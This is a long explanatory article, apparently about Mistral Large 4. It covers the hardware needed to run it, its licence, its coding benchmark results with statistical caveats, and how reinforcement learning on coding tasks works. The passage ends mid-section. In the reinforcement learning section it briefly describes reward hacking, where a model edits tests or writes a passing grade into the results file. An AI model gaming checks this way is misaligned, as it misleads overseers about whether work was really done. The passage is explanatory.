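For a single user, memory speed limits how fast the model can write, because the chip has to read all the active parameters for each new token. In the 1-bit version, the 49 billion active parameters take up about 11 GB at an average of 1.8 bits each. A high-end Mac Studio, Apple's desktop workstation, reads roughly 800 GB per second, so it could write at most about 70 tokens per second. An ordinary PC with enough memory reads about 100 GB per second, which allows at most about nine. Actual speeds will be lower, partly because the parameters that every token uses are probably among those Unsloth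 stores with more bits.

Processing a long prompt is a bigger problem for desktop machines, because it depends on arithmetic speed rather than memory speed. A prompt of 100,000 tokens takes at least 10¹⁶ operations. A strong desktop GPU of this kind can reasonably be expected to perform 30 trillion operations per second, so it would need more than five minutes before producing any output. Desktop machines are therefore a poor fit for coding agents that work through large projects, though the cache avoids processing the same text twice.

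An individual with a 256 GB Mac Studio or two Nvidia DGX Spark desktops can run the 1-bit version for private conversations and experiments. The 2-bit version in practice requires a Mac with 512 GB. Unsloth's 4-bit version suits a university group or small company that already owns a server with at least 768 GB of system RAM and can accept slow answers.

A team that wants to use the model all day realistically needs at least four B300 or eight B200 GPUs. Renting an eight-GPU server costs tens of thousands of dollars a month, so this makes most sense for organisations that cannot send their data elsewhere, such as banks, hospitals and public authorities. Running the full 8-bit version with long contexts and many users is mainly for large companies, national computing centres and cloud providers. Any of them that sell access to it also need Mistral's permission.

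## What does the licence allow, and who needs a separate agreement?

Mistral requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to hosted models. This rule clearly applies to a cloud company that sells API access and not to a bank that runs the model for its own staff, but it is much less clear whether it applies to some products and services in between.

The licence is called the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, and developers had to wait three weeks to see its terms. On the day of the preview, Franzen reported that Mistral planned a custom licence. On 9 October, Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' promises, noted that Mistral's documentation still listed the licence as "Coming soon". KIberblick found the final terms more generous than many had feared.

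The fear was reasonable, because Mistral had restricted its models before. Mistral (2024) introduced a Non-Production License and used it for the coding model Codestral. Devstral 2, a coding model from December 2025, had a "modified MIT" licence that excluded any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Mistral Medium 3.5's weights also had a modified MIT licence, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Large 4 has a modified MIT licence too, so users can learn little from the name alone about what they may do.

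### What the clauses cover

The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the software, as long as every copy includes the copyright notice and the licence text. The software comes without any warranty.

Mistral's version is also short and keeps most of this freedom. According to KIberblick, it permits commercial and non-commercial use, modification, further training and redistribution. Anyone who passes on the weights has to include the licence notice, but an ordinary product that uses the model doesn't have to display Mistral's name.

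Unsloth modifies and redistributes the model, and its compressed versions carry the same licence label as the original. A hosting company can't avoid Mistral's restriction by downloading Unsloth's copy, because Unsloth can't grant rights it never received.

The second paragraph requires a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, either itself or through an affiliate, to get a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. According to KIberblick, a business meets this definition if third parties both reach the model through an API or another hosted endpoint and have substantial control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data. The definition excludes products that build the model into specific functions, and services that only forward requests to a model someone else runs.

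There is no revenue threshold, so a two-person hosting company needs permission just as a large cloud provider does.

### Four cases

A bank that runs Large 4 on its own servers for its staff needs no separate agreement. It may fine-tune the model on internal documents and use it in profitable work such as credit analysis. Renting the servers shouldn't change this if the bank installs and controls the model itself. The bank may need an agreement if its IT department also serves other companies in the same group, since a separately incorporated subsidiary could count as a third party.

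The second case is a software firm whose product calls the model in the background, such as an accounting program that uses Large 4 to read invoices and fill in the amounts. The customer supplies the invoice but can't give the model any other task, so the firm has built the model into a specific function and needs no separate agreement.

If the firm adds a chat window, customers write their own prompts, and the licence does not specify when this gives them "meaningful control over the inputs". KIberblick advises firms to ask Mistral before building a product that gives users wide freedom in prompting. A chat that answers only questions about the customer's accounts is probably still a specific function. A general assistant that follows any instruction is much closer to reselling the model, even if the customer never sees an API.

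A cloud company that sells API access clearly needs an agreement, because its customers write the prompts and usually choose settings such as the reasoning mode. It would still need one if it gave each customer a private copy behind a separate endpoint, since the customer would still be a third party with control over a hosted model. A company that only rents out GPUs, on which customers install the model themselves, probably needs no agreement. The case is less clear if the cloud company provides a ready-made installer.

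In the fourth case, a consultancy hosts a fine-tuned copy for a client. This seems to meet every part of the definition, even if the project is small. The client is a third party, reaches the model through a hosted endpoint, writes the prompts and probably supplied the training data. So the consultancy should assume it needs an agreement, unless the client can use the model only through a few fixed functions.

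The consultancy could avoid the problem by fine-tuning the model and handing over the weights with the licence notice. The client would then run the model for its own staff, as the bank does. If the consultancy also manages the client's server, the answer may depend on who controls the server and whose account is billed for it.

### Where the wording leaves doubt

The rule on affiliates could affect companies that don't host models themselves. For example, the German retail group Schwarz owns both the supermarket chain Lidl and the cloud provider STACKIT, which sells access to hosted language models. If STACKIT counts as a Model as a Service business, Lidl would need Mistral's permission to build Large 4 into a shopping app, but an unrelated supermarket would not.

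Whether STACKIT counts could depend on which models the definition covers. KIberblick's summary refers to third parties' access to "the model", which suggests that only companies hosting Large 4 count. Under a broader reading, any company selling access to a language model would count.

It is also unclear whether hosting companies can use Large 4 internally for free. KIberblick describes internal use as free, but also reports that a Model as a Service company needs a licence for every commercial use. A cloud provider that wants its own engineers to use Large 4 as a coding assistant could read the terms either way, and would be wise to get an answer in writing.

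The restriction concerns commercial use, so a university that gives its researchers free access should be outside it. The mathematics workspace Open Math OS is probably outside it too, since a foundation runs it.

Mistral might also have trouble enforcing the licence in court. Copyright normally protects works that people create, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers model weights, which a training process produces. Large cloud providers are unlikely to test this, because they have reputations to protect and often want to do other business with Mistral.

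### Which other companies offer the model?

OpenRouter offers Large 4 but mainly passes requests on to other companies' servers, so it probably fits the exclusion for forwarding. A company that runs the model on those servers would still need Mistral's permission. Nvidia and Microsoft also offer the model, but what they pay Mistral, if anything, is not public.

For customers of these services, the contract with the provider matters more than the open-weight licence. Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms* are general rather than specific to Large 4, but they give an idea of what to expect. They let customers use Mistral's products, including customised versions, internally and integrate them into their own offerings. Mistral owns its products and most modifications, but certain developments belong to the customer. Mistral's general data processing agreement applies to its own API.

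### Why open weights are not open source

The Open Source Initiative maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source. Under this definition, a licence may not discriminate against people or groups, or prevent anyone from using the software in a particular line of business. Mistral's licence does not meet the definition because it gives hosting companies fewer rights than everyone else.

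The Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI systems in 2024. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also release the parameters, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, quotes the Open Source Initiative as warning that open weights "differ significantly from Open Source AI" because code, data and documentation are missing.

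Large 4 would therefore fail the AI definition even if Mistral dropped the hosting restriction. Large 3 also failed it, despite its standard open-source licence, because Mistral gave no information about the pretraining or fine-tuning data, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Writing for the same index, Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of "open-washing", or presenting open weights as open source, when it released Large 3.

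Mistral describes Large 4 inconsistently. The headline of its release post correctly calls the model "open weight", but *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (Dotson, 2026) quotes science executive Pierre Stock calling it "ML4 OSS", and OSS usually stands for open-source software. Mensch told Dotson's publication that "open source is essential" to keep advanced AI from ending up with a few companies. Liesenfeld's criticism applies more strongly to statements like these than it did to Large 3, because the new licence is more restrictive.

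The distinction also matters under the EU's AI Act, which exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out the exemption if some uses require a separate commercial licence, so Large 4 should not qualify. An open-source licence would probably have made little difference, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and Large 4's training probably used enough computing power to put it in that category.

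### How the terms compare with other models

| | Large 4 | Large 3 | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | Modified MIT | Apache 2.0 | Moonshot's own terms |
| Separate agreement | For any company that sells hosted access | Never | From $20 million in group revenue |
| Name shown in products | Not required | Not required | Required for very large products |

The Apache 2.0 licence has a few more requirements than MIT. For example, people who distribute a modified version must mark the files they changed. Apache 2.0 also gives users an explicit licence to contributors' patents that cover their contributions, which the standard MIT text lacks.

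Apache 2.0 also describes its copyright licence as perpetual and irrevocable, but the standard MIT text does not use those words. Companies that choose Large 4 because they fear losing access to a closed model should check whether Mistral's version does.

Kimi K3's licence is easier than Large 4's for a small hosting company, which can stay below Moonshot's revenue threshold. A company with a very large consumer product may prefer Mistral's terms, because Moonshot requires such a product to display the model's name in its interface.

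Zhipu and DeepSeek released earlier models, including GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, under the unmodified MIT licence. If they kept it for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, anyone can sell access to those models without asking permission, and Large 4 has the strictest terms of the group for small hosts. IntuitionLabs advises companies to check the licence of the exact version they plan to deploy, because terms can change between releases.

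### Why restrict hosting?

Mistral has to recover the cost of training the model, while a company that downloads the weights pays only to run them. Under Large 3's licence, a cloud provider could offer the same model as Mistral at a lower price and owe Mistral nothing. The new licence lets Mistral charge such a provider or refuse permission. These fees matter because Mistral has raised far less than its largest competitors. Mensch put its total at roughly $6 billion in three years, against hundreds of billions for other labs.

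The database company MongoDB made a similar licence change in 2018, as did the search engine company Elastic in 2021, because cloud companies were selling hosted versions of their products. Amazon responded by developing its own version of Elastic's software from the last open-source release. Hosting companies can't do the same with Large 4 because Mistral never released it under an open-source licence, but they can still build on Large 3.

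Maier considers the restriction a reasonable business choice. It is milder than the Research License on the earlier Mistral Large and will not affect most companies.

The main objection is that the restriction reduces competition among hosts, and most customers need a host because the model requires so much hardware. KIberblick points out that the companies affected include European cloud companies that sell open models. The restriction also weakens Mistral's argument about continuity of access. If Mistral ends its agreement with a hosting company, that company's customers could lose the service at short notice. They could still download the weights and run them on rented servers, but would have to pay for a whole server even if they used it for only an hour a day.

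## How does it compare with other open models, especially at coding?

When Mistral released the weights, Large 4 was about level with the best Chinese open-weight models at coding and far ahead of the American models on Mistral's charts. It ranks lower on tests that also cover science, office work and factual knowledge. At least one American open-weight model now appears to be ahead of it on those tests.

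### The rivals

Mistral's coding charts mainly compare Large 4 with three Chinese models and two American ones:

- GLM-5.3 comes from Zhipu, a Chinese company that also goes by the name Z.ai.
- Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot, also in China. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 50 billion per token, so it needs far more memory than Large 4 and about the same amount of arithmetic.
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of the charts specify version 1017, which probably stands for 17 October.
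- Muse Spark Open comes from Meta, the American owner of Facebook.
- Beam 1.0 comes from the American start-up Reflection AI, which announced it the day before the Large 4 preview.

The charts leave out some strong models. For example, Mistral compared Large 4 with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, on security but not on coding.

### What do the coding tests ask?

FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, each a change to a real open-source project, and Cognition built them with maintainers of such projects, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. Each attempt is checked against tests that the model can't see and a list of further criteria, some of which are blocking. An attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero. Any other attempt scores at least 70%, and meeting the non-blocking criteria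 raises its score towards 100%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. A task's score is the average across attempts, so a model that scored 0, 80% and 90% in three attempts would get 57%.

Large 4 scored 19.7%, the highest result on Mistral's chart. Under these scoring rules, it must have passed every blocking check in between 20% and 28% of its attempts. So even the best open models usually produce a change that a maintainer would reject.

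Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, which a model completes by typing commands. They include "payments-pipeline-fix", "live-database-cutover" and "freecad-impeller", so they cover much more than ordinary programming. An attempt gets credit only if it passes every test for the task. All the scores on Mistral's chart except the preview's come from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
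| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 4 | 19.7% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.8% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.3% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14.2% | Not shown |
| Muse Spark Open | Not shown | 6% |
| Beam 1.0 | 2.9% | 3% |

One advantage of FrontierCode as evidence is that Cognition keeps its tasks private, so they are unlikely to have been in anyone's training data. Terminal-Bench's tasks and reference solutions are public, and Mistral has not disclosed what text it trained on. Artificial Analysis checks whether an agent looked up a solution during the test, but this can't show whether the model saw it in training.

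The third measure, the Coding Agent Index, is the plain average of three tests: one on making changes to code, Terminal-Bench, and SWE-Atlas-QnA, which has 124 questions about how a project's code works. An answer to one of these questions counts only if it meets every criterion, and each question has about ten. Large 4 scored 48% on the index, which Mistral calls "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, and used 47% fewer tokens per task.

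The index is easy to misread because its tests keep changing. Earlier in October, the preview scored 49.8%, slightly more than the final release, but on a different set of tests. Artificial Analysis then replaced DeepSWE, on which the preview scored 61.7%, with an older version of FrontierCode. The final release would have scored at least 54% on the earlier set, provided that three more weeks of training had not made it worse at DeepSWE or SWE-Atlas-QnA.

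In November, Artificial Analysis switched to the harder FrontierCode 2.0 and updated the grading of Terminal-Bench. If Large 4 does about as well on these tests as in the earlier runs, its index score should fall to around 40%.

### How much is a one-point lead worth?

Stanciuc described Large 4 as "just ahead" of GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench, where the rounded scores were 41% and 40%. Each model made three attempts at each of 66 tasks, or 198 in total. A score of 41% means 81 or 82 passes and 40% means 79 or 80, so Large 4 led by one to three passes.

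Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, it can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose that each model gets the same result every time on 44 of the tasks and has an even chance on the other 22. The 66 attempts at those 22 tasks then work like coin tosses, and the number of passes has a standard deviation of:

√(66 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.1 passes, or about 2.1 percentage points

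The gap between two models' scores varies √2 times as much as either score, or by about 2.9 points. Even if Large 4 really were one point better, GLM-5.3 would score higher in about a third of reruns.

The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty. If the 66 tasks are treated as a sample of terminal work in general, each model's score has a standard error of up to six points. The standard error for the difference between two models is somewhat smaller because they attempted the same tasks. Large 4's ten-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is probably real but could be much smaller on other tasks. Its leads of 20 points over Kimi K3 and 35 or more over the two American models are too large to be due to chance.

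The lead on FrontierCode is smaller still, at 0.4 points. If Cognition made three attempts per task, as Artificial Analysis does, and a successful attempt earned 85% on average, the lead is about two successful attempts out of 396. Random variation between runs could shift each model's score by up to 1.8 points and the gap between two models by up to 2.5. Large 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are within 2.4 points of one another, so the test can't reliably rank them.

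The Coding Agent Index is more reliable than Terminal-Bench alone because it averages three tests. Calculated the same way, its standard error from repeated runs is under two points. The tie with GLM-5.3 is therefore more informative than the one-point lead, since a large difference in overall coding ability would probably have shown up in the index.

### How the harness changes the score

In these tests, the model only writes text, and the harness turns it into actions. The harness first sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a command, such as one that runs the project's tests. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and prompts the model for the next step. This continues until the model signals that the work is finished or reaches a limit.

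The harness can determine whether a model succeeds. For its general ranking, Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench in mini-swe-agent, a simple harness that allows the model up to 500 steps and always includes the full record of its work. Other harnesses summarise older steps, which saves tokens but can lose a detail the model needs later. For FrontierCode, Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, Stirrup, which lets a command run in the background while the model does something else. A model may also do better with tools that resemble those it used in training.

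Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* reports each result for a specific combination of model, harness and settings. Charts that compare models often leave out the harness and settings.

Franzen found a good example in the preview's results on DeepSWE. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, this test has 113 problems in five programming languages, and its developer, Datacurve, took them from private code to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. Mistral's chart put Large 4 first. Franzen looked for the rivals' figures elsewhere and found that they matched numbers from different set-ups:

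| Model | Score on Mistral's chart | Where the same figure appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large 4 preview | 62% | Private test by Artificial Analysis |
| GLM-5.3 | 61% | Reflection AI's comparison |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 57% | Artificial Analysis, with the Codex harness |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51% | Reflection AI's comparison |
| Beam | 44% | Reflection AI's comparison |

The public DeepSWE leaderboard uses each model's best published configuration, which creates its own bias towards models that people have tried in many harnesses. But its results differ from Mistral's, which shows that Large 4's lead of about one point, or roughly one problem out of 113, depended on which results Mistral chose for its rivals.

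Mistral said in a footnote that Artificial Analysis had measured the scores privately, before the harness was public. Outsiders therefore couldn't repeat the test at the time. It is unclear from the footnote whether Artificial Analysis had tested the rivals the same way. If it had, the comparison would be fairer than Franzen's search suggests.

The final release's results are easier to trust because Artificial Analysis publishes its procedure. But two rows in the Coding Agent Index can use different harnesses, and models have different reasoning settings. Large 4's highest setting is "high", while Artificial Analysis lists GLM-5.3 at "max" and Muse Spark Open at "xhigh". These labels don't measure the amount of thinking on a common scale.

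Refusals can also lower a model's score. The index includes some security work, and an attempt scores zero if the model refuses to continue, so a cautious model can lose points without being worse at coding. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of attempts that refusals blocked. If that share is 2%, refusals lowered the model's score by at most two points.

### What did human graders prefer?

Mistral also arranged two comparisons through Surge AI, a company that hires people to evaluate AI output. In both, the graders didn't know which model wrote each answer.

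For the preview, professional annotators rated code from five models on a scale from 1 to 5. For the final release, graders saw two answers to the same prompt side by side and chose the better one.

| Model | Average rating, preview test | How often graders preferred Large 4 to it, final test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.22 | Not included |
| Large 4 preview | 3.74 | Not included |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.60 | 64% |
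| Kimi K3 | 3.59 | 64% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.40 | Not included |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not included | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not included | 22% |

The win rates against GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are the best evidence that Large 4 is better than its open rivals in ways programmers notice. GLM-5.3 matches it on the Coding Agent Index, but graders preferred Large 4's answers nearly twice as often as GLM-5.3's. This may be because automatic tests mostly check whether code works, while people also care how readable it is and how well the model explains it.

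Mistral doesn't say how many prompts Surge used, so it's hard to judge how much weight to give the numbers. A win rate of 64% would be more than two standard errors above an even split with about 50 prompts, but 56% would need nearly 280. The advantage over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is therefore much less certain than the other two. Mistral also doesn't say how it chose the prompts, and it has an interest in the result because it commissioned the test of its own model.

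The gap between Large 4 and the best closed models is much wider than the gaps between open models. Graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78% of prompts, a more lopsided result than in any of Large 4's comparisons with open models. The two Surge tests used different methods and different versions of Claude, so they can't show whether Large 4 was catching up with Anthropic's models.

### How does it do beyond coding?

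Artificial Analysis's best-known ranking is the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Coding makes up only a quarter of the score:

| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | Long office projects (15%), tasks in business software (5%), questions on long documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench (10%) |
| Science | Research tasks in a terminal (15%), physics problems (10%) |
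| General | Factual questions, with credit for not making up answers (15%), difficult exam questions (10%) |

Large 4 scores 26 on this index, and Maier found it in tenth place out of 23 models in one comparison. With the medium reasoning setting, it scores 23, according to *Mistral*, Artificial Analysis' page on the company's models. Both scores are far higher than the 5 scored by the older Mistral Medium 3.5.

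Artificial Analysis has introduced a new version of its index with harder tests since October, when the preview scored 38. The preview scores 25 on the new version, so a score of 26 is not a decline. Scores from different versions can't be compared, but the order of the models within one version is still meaningful.

### Is it the best open model for coding?

At the end of October, Large 4 was arguably tied for first place among open models. It was at or near the top of every coding test Mistral published, while each of its closest rivals had at least one weaker result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nearly matched it on FrontierCode but was ten points behind on Terminal-Bench. GLM-5.3 was close on all the automatic tests, but human graders rated it clearly lower.

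The scores still don't justify calling Large 4 the "best" open model. Its leads on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench were smaller than the likely variation between runs, and Mistral itself described the index result as a tie. Mistral also published no coding comparison with Xiaomi's model. Someone choosing between Large 4 and GLM-5.3 would learn more from trying both on their own projects than from these rankings.

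Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is a serious challenger. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the Chinese edition of its open-weight comparison, gives it and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the highest Intelligence Index scores of any open-weight models. Coding makes up only a quarter of the index, so this doesn't prove that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at coding. Its predecessor scored 20 points below Large 4 on Terminal-Bench, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would have needed a large improvement to catch up there. Until both models have results from the same coding tests, Mistral's claim applies only as of 29 October.

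### Is it the best open model from outside China?

Mistral made its strongest comparison at the preview, when it said Large 4 was "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe". The coding evidence available at release strongly supported this. On Terminal-Bench, Beam 1.0 scored 3% and Muse Spark Open 6%, and Large 4's 35-point lead is too large to be explained by chance or harness effects.

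On general ability, Nolan reported Mistral's claim to have the best open model built in the West, and Maier agreed on 9 November that it was the strongest from outside China. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that the preview was the best model from outside the United States and China. That ranking includes closed models but leaves out all American ones, so it doesn't support Mistral's claim.

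The general claim no longer appears to be true. Artificial Analysis currently places Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, directly after GLM-5.3 among open-weight models on its Intelligence Index. Large 4 is not among the four models it names at the top. Large 4 could still be better than Inkling 2 Small at coding, since Mistral's coding charts don't include that model.

### Is it among the best open models overall?

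The claim that Large 4 is "among the best" open models is the most modest one, and it holds up if that means roughly the top ten. Downing reported that in October the preview was behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek on the Intelligence Index. At least four open models are also ahead of the final release in the current comparison, so Large 4 was fifth at best both times.

Mistral describes the model more carefully on Hugging Face than in its launch posts. As Maier notes, Mistral says there that Large 4 is the best open-weight model from the West but acknowledges that the leading Chinese models are ahead.

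Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, but any multilingual strength barely counts in this ranking because the Intelligence Index is mainly in English. Artificial Analysis has a separate multilingual test, but it covers only six of the European Union's 24 official languages. A business that needs good Polish or Greek would have to run its own comparison.

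## What changed between the preview and the final release?

The final release is the preview model after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only from 25 to 26 on the much broader Intelligence Index. Its Coding Agent Index score fell from 49.8% to 48%, almost certainly because Artificial Analysis changed the tests between the two measurements.

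### How does reinforcement learning on coding tasks work?

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts at tasks, so the developer needs tasks and a way to check the results.

Each round starts with the model attempting a task, such as fixing a bug, in an isolated copy of the project. It reads files, runs commands and edits code until it finishes or reaches a limit. Because the model picks its tokens partly at random, the developer can run the same task several times and get different attempts.

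A program then checks the result. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes an example from Terminal-Bench in which the model has to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. One check compares the new code's answers with the original's, and another requires the new code to run at least 5,000 times as fast on average. This is a test task, and Mistral may not have trained on it, but training needs similar checks because people could not grade tens of thousands of attempts by hand.

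The check produces a number called the reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A common method compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = reward − average reward for the task

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two of them pass, so the average reward is 0.25:

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage | Effect of the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 that passed | 1 | +0.75 | The model becomes more likely to write these tokens |
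| 6 that failed | 0 | −0.25 | The model becomes less likely to write these tokens |

The last step is to adjust the parameters slightly, in proportion to the advantages. The updated model then attempts more tasks. The reward covers the whole attempt, so a useless command in a successful attempt also becomes slightly more likely. This mostly evens out over many attempts, because useless commands appear in failed attempts too.

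If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need many tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

They also need checks that are hard to cheat. A model might edit the tests or write a passing grade into the results file. Artificial Analysis calls this reward hacking and gives such attempts zero in its own tests. Undetected cheating does more damage in training, because the update makes the model more likely to cheat again.

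### Has Mistral published its method?

Mistral has described the scale of its reinforcement learning but little of the method. It trained on just under half of the tokens from its rollouts, and may have dropped the others because they came from tasks where every attempt got the same reward. Mistral's 2025 paper on Magistral, its first reasoning model, described dropping such tasks.

Mistral promised the "post-training methodology" in its preview post but had apparently not published it in full by the release, since KIberblick wrote a day later that the technical report was still to come. In the release post, Mistral credits the improvement to more reinforcement learning and to feedback from preview users.

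Stanciuc likewise reported that customer feedback guided the extra training. This could mean that Mistral added tasks like those customers had trouble with, trained on their ratings, or only used their comments to set priorities.

A useful technical report would specify the tasks, how many attempts the model made at each, and whether another AI model graded the code's quality. It would also include whether shorter attempts earned a higher reward, which could help explain why the final release uses fewer tokens.

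### How much better did the model get?

On Terminal-Bench, the preview passed 56 of its 198 attempts and the final release passed 81 or 82. The gain of about 13 points is too large to be luck. It is more than four times the likely random variation between two runs, estimated in the previous section at roughly 2.9 points.

A difference in the test set-up could explain part of it. Mistral labels the preview's 28% "selfreported" in its release chart, but its preview post attributes the figure to a private test by Artificial Analysis. Both could be accurate if Artificial Analysis ran the test and never published the result. Mistral doesn't name the harness in its footnote on the test, so outsiders can't confirm that both versions were tested with the same one.

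The Intelligence Index gives a broader picture:

| Model | Version of the index | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preview | 4.3.2 | 38 |
| Preview | 5 | 25 |
| Final release | 5 | 26 |

The first score comes from 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, and the second from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October, two days before Mistral released the weights. Version 5 removed three older tests and added FrontierCode 2.0 and 70 scientific research tasks on which most open-weight models scored below 10%. According to Le Fil IA, twelve models with published or announced weights lost 12 to 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The preview's 13-point loss was therefore typical of open models.

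On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, the extra training raised the score by one point. Because index scores are rounded, the true increase could be anything from almost zero to almost two points. Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of the index, so a 13-point gain there would add 1.3 points by itself, and the other eight tests together would have contributed between −1.3 and +0.7 points. This calculation is approximate because the index runs Terminal-Bench in a different harness, but it suggests that three weeks of training made the model much better at terminal work and changed its general ability very little.

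It is less clear how far the improvement extends to other kinds of coding. Training on tasks similar to Terminal-Bench's could raise the score without helping as much elsewhere. FrontierCode 2.0 would be a better check because it is private. Artificial Analysis needed a FrontierCode result to calculate the preview's version 5 score, so a fair before-and-after comparison should be possible.

### Why did the Coding Agent Index go down?

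The preview's score on the Coding Agent Index was the average of DeepSWE, SWE-Atlas-QnA and Terminal-Bench:

(61.7 + 59.4 + 28.3) ÷ 3 = 49.8

The final release averaged 48% across three tests, so its scores add up to about 144. Terminal-Bench accounts for 41 of that, which leaves 103 for the other two tests, or an average of 51.5. The preview averaged 60.6 on those two, DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas-QnA. If the tests stayed the same, the model became an average of nine points worse at changing code and answering questions about it in the same three weeks that it gained 13 points on terminal work, which is possible but unlikely.

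The tests did not stay the same. Artificial Analysis has used three versions of the index since September:

| Version | In use | Test of changing code | Terminal test | Judge for SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | September to October | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 2.0 | October to November | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Luna |
| 2.1 | From November | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | GPT-6 Luna |

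The preview's three tests match version 1.5 of the Coding Agent Index, as described in Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*. Artificial Analysis doesn't give the day in October when it switched to version 2.0, and Mistral doesn't say which version produced the 48%. Mistral's coding charts for the final release show only one of the three component scores, the 41% on Terminal-Bench.

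The missing scores can be estimated from FrontierCode 2.0, where Large 4 scored about the same as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3. Cognition reports that those two models scored 43.9% and 44.2% on the easier FrontierCode 1.1. If Large 4 also scored about 44% there, its SWE-Atlas-QnA score would be 103 − 44 = 59%, almost the same as the preview's 59.4%.

So the switch to version 2.0 is enough to explain the drop, even if the model lost no ability. Replacing a score of 61.7% with one of about 44% lowers the average by 5.9 points, and the improvement on Terminal-Bench raises it by 4.2, leaving it at 48.1%.

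Version 2.1 doesn't fit the score Mistral published, because it started in November, after the score was out. Large 4 also scored 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, so it would have needed 83% on SWE-Atlas-QnA to average 48%.

The close match for version 2.0 is partly luck, since the new judge could also have changed the SWE-Atlas-QnA score. Artificial Analysis also reworded 127 of the test's 1,306 criteria and now takes five votes on each. Small changes in strictness add up because each answer must meet about ten criteria. An answer with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion passes 58% of the time, compared with 52% if the chance is 94%. The model's real SWE-Atlas-QnA score could therefore be several points away from 59%, and its FrontierCode 1.1 score would then differ by the same amount in the other direction.

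The harness may have changed too, and results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on FrontierCode 2.0 suggest that this can affect scores a lot. Cognition reports 19.3% for the model, while Artificial Analysis reports 28% using its own harness. Some of that difference may come from the model version, because Artificial Analysis lists version 1017 and Cognition doesn't specify one.

Artificial Analysis advises comparing index scores only within the current set of tests. By that rule, the scores of 49.8% and 48% can't show whether Large 4 got better or worse.

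### Do the revised tests reveal a weakness?

*Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026), from the French technology news site LeMagIT, argues that Artificial Analysis's revised tests show the model's shortcomings in programming. This is a fair description of what the model can do, but it doesn't show that the model got worse.

Cognition's tasks include requirements that the prompt leaves out. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in another part, and a thorough programmer would fix both. Reference solutions in FrontierCode 2.0 also modify 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5% between the two versions, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 lost more than half of their scores. Large 4 scored 19.7%, which is similar to other open models.

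Reinforcement learning may contribute to this gap. It is easy to write a program that checks whether code passes its tests, but much harder to write one that checks whether the code follows a project's conventions or reuses existing code. Training that rewards only passing tests does little to teach a model these other skills. Mistral hasn't said which checks it used.

### Are there really no signs of saturation?

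In its release post, Mistral says that gains "continue to accelerate, with no signs of saturation". Saturation here means that more training brings smaller and smaller improvements.

The published Terminal-Bench results can't support either half of that sentence, because they consist of two points, 28.3% on 6 October and 41% on 29 October. Any number of curves pass through two points. Three simple ones give very different forecasts for another three weeks of training:

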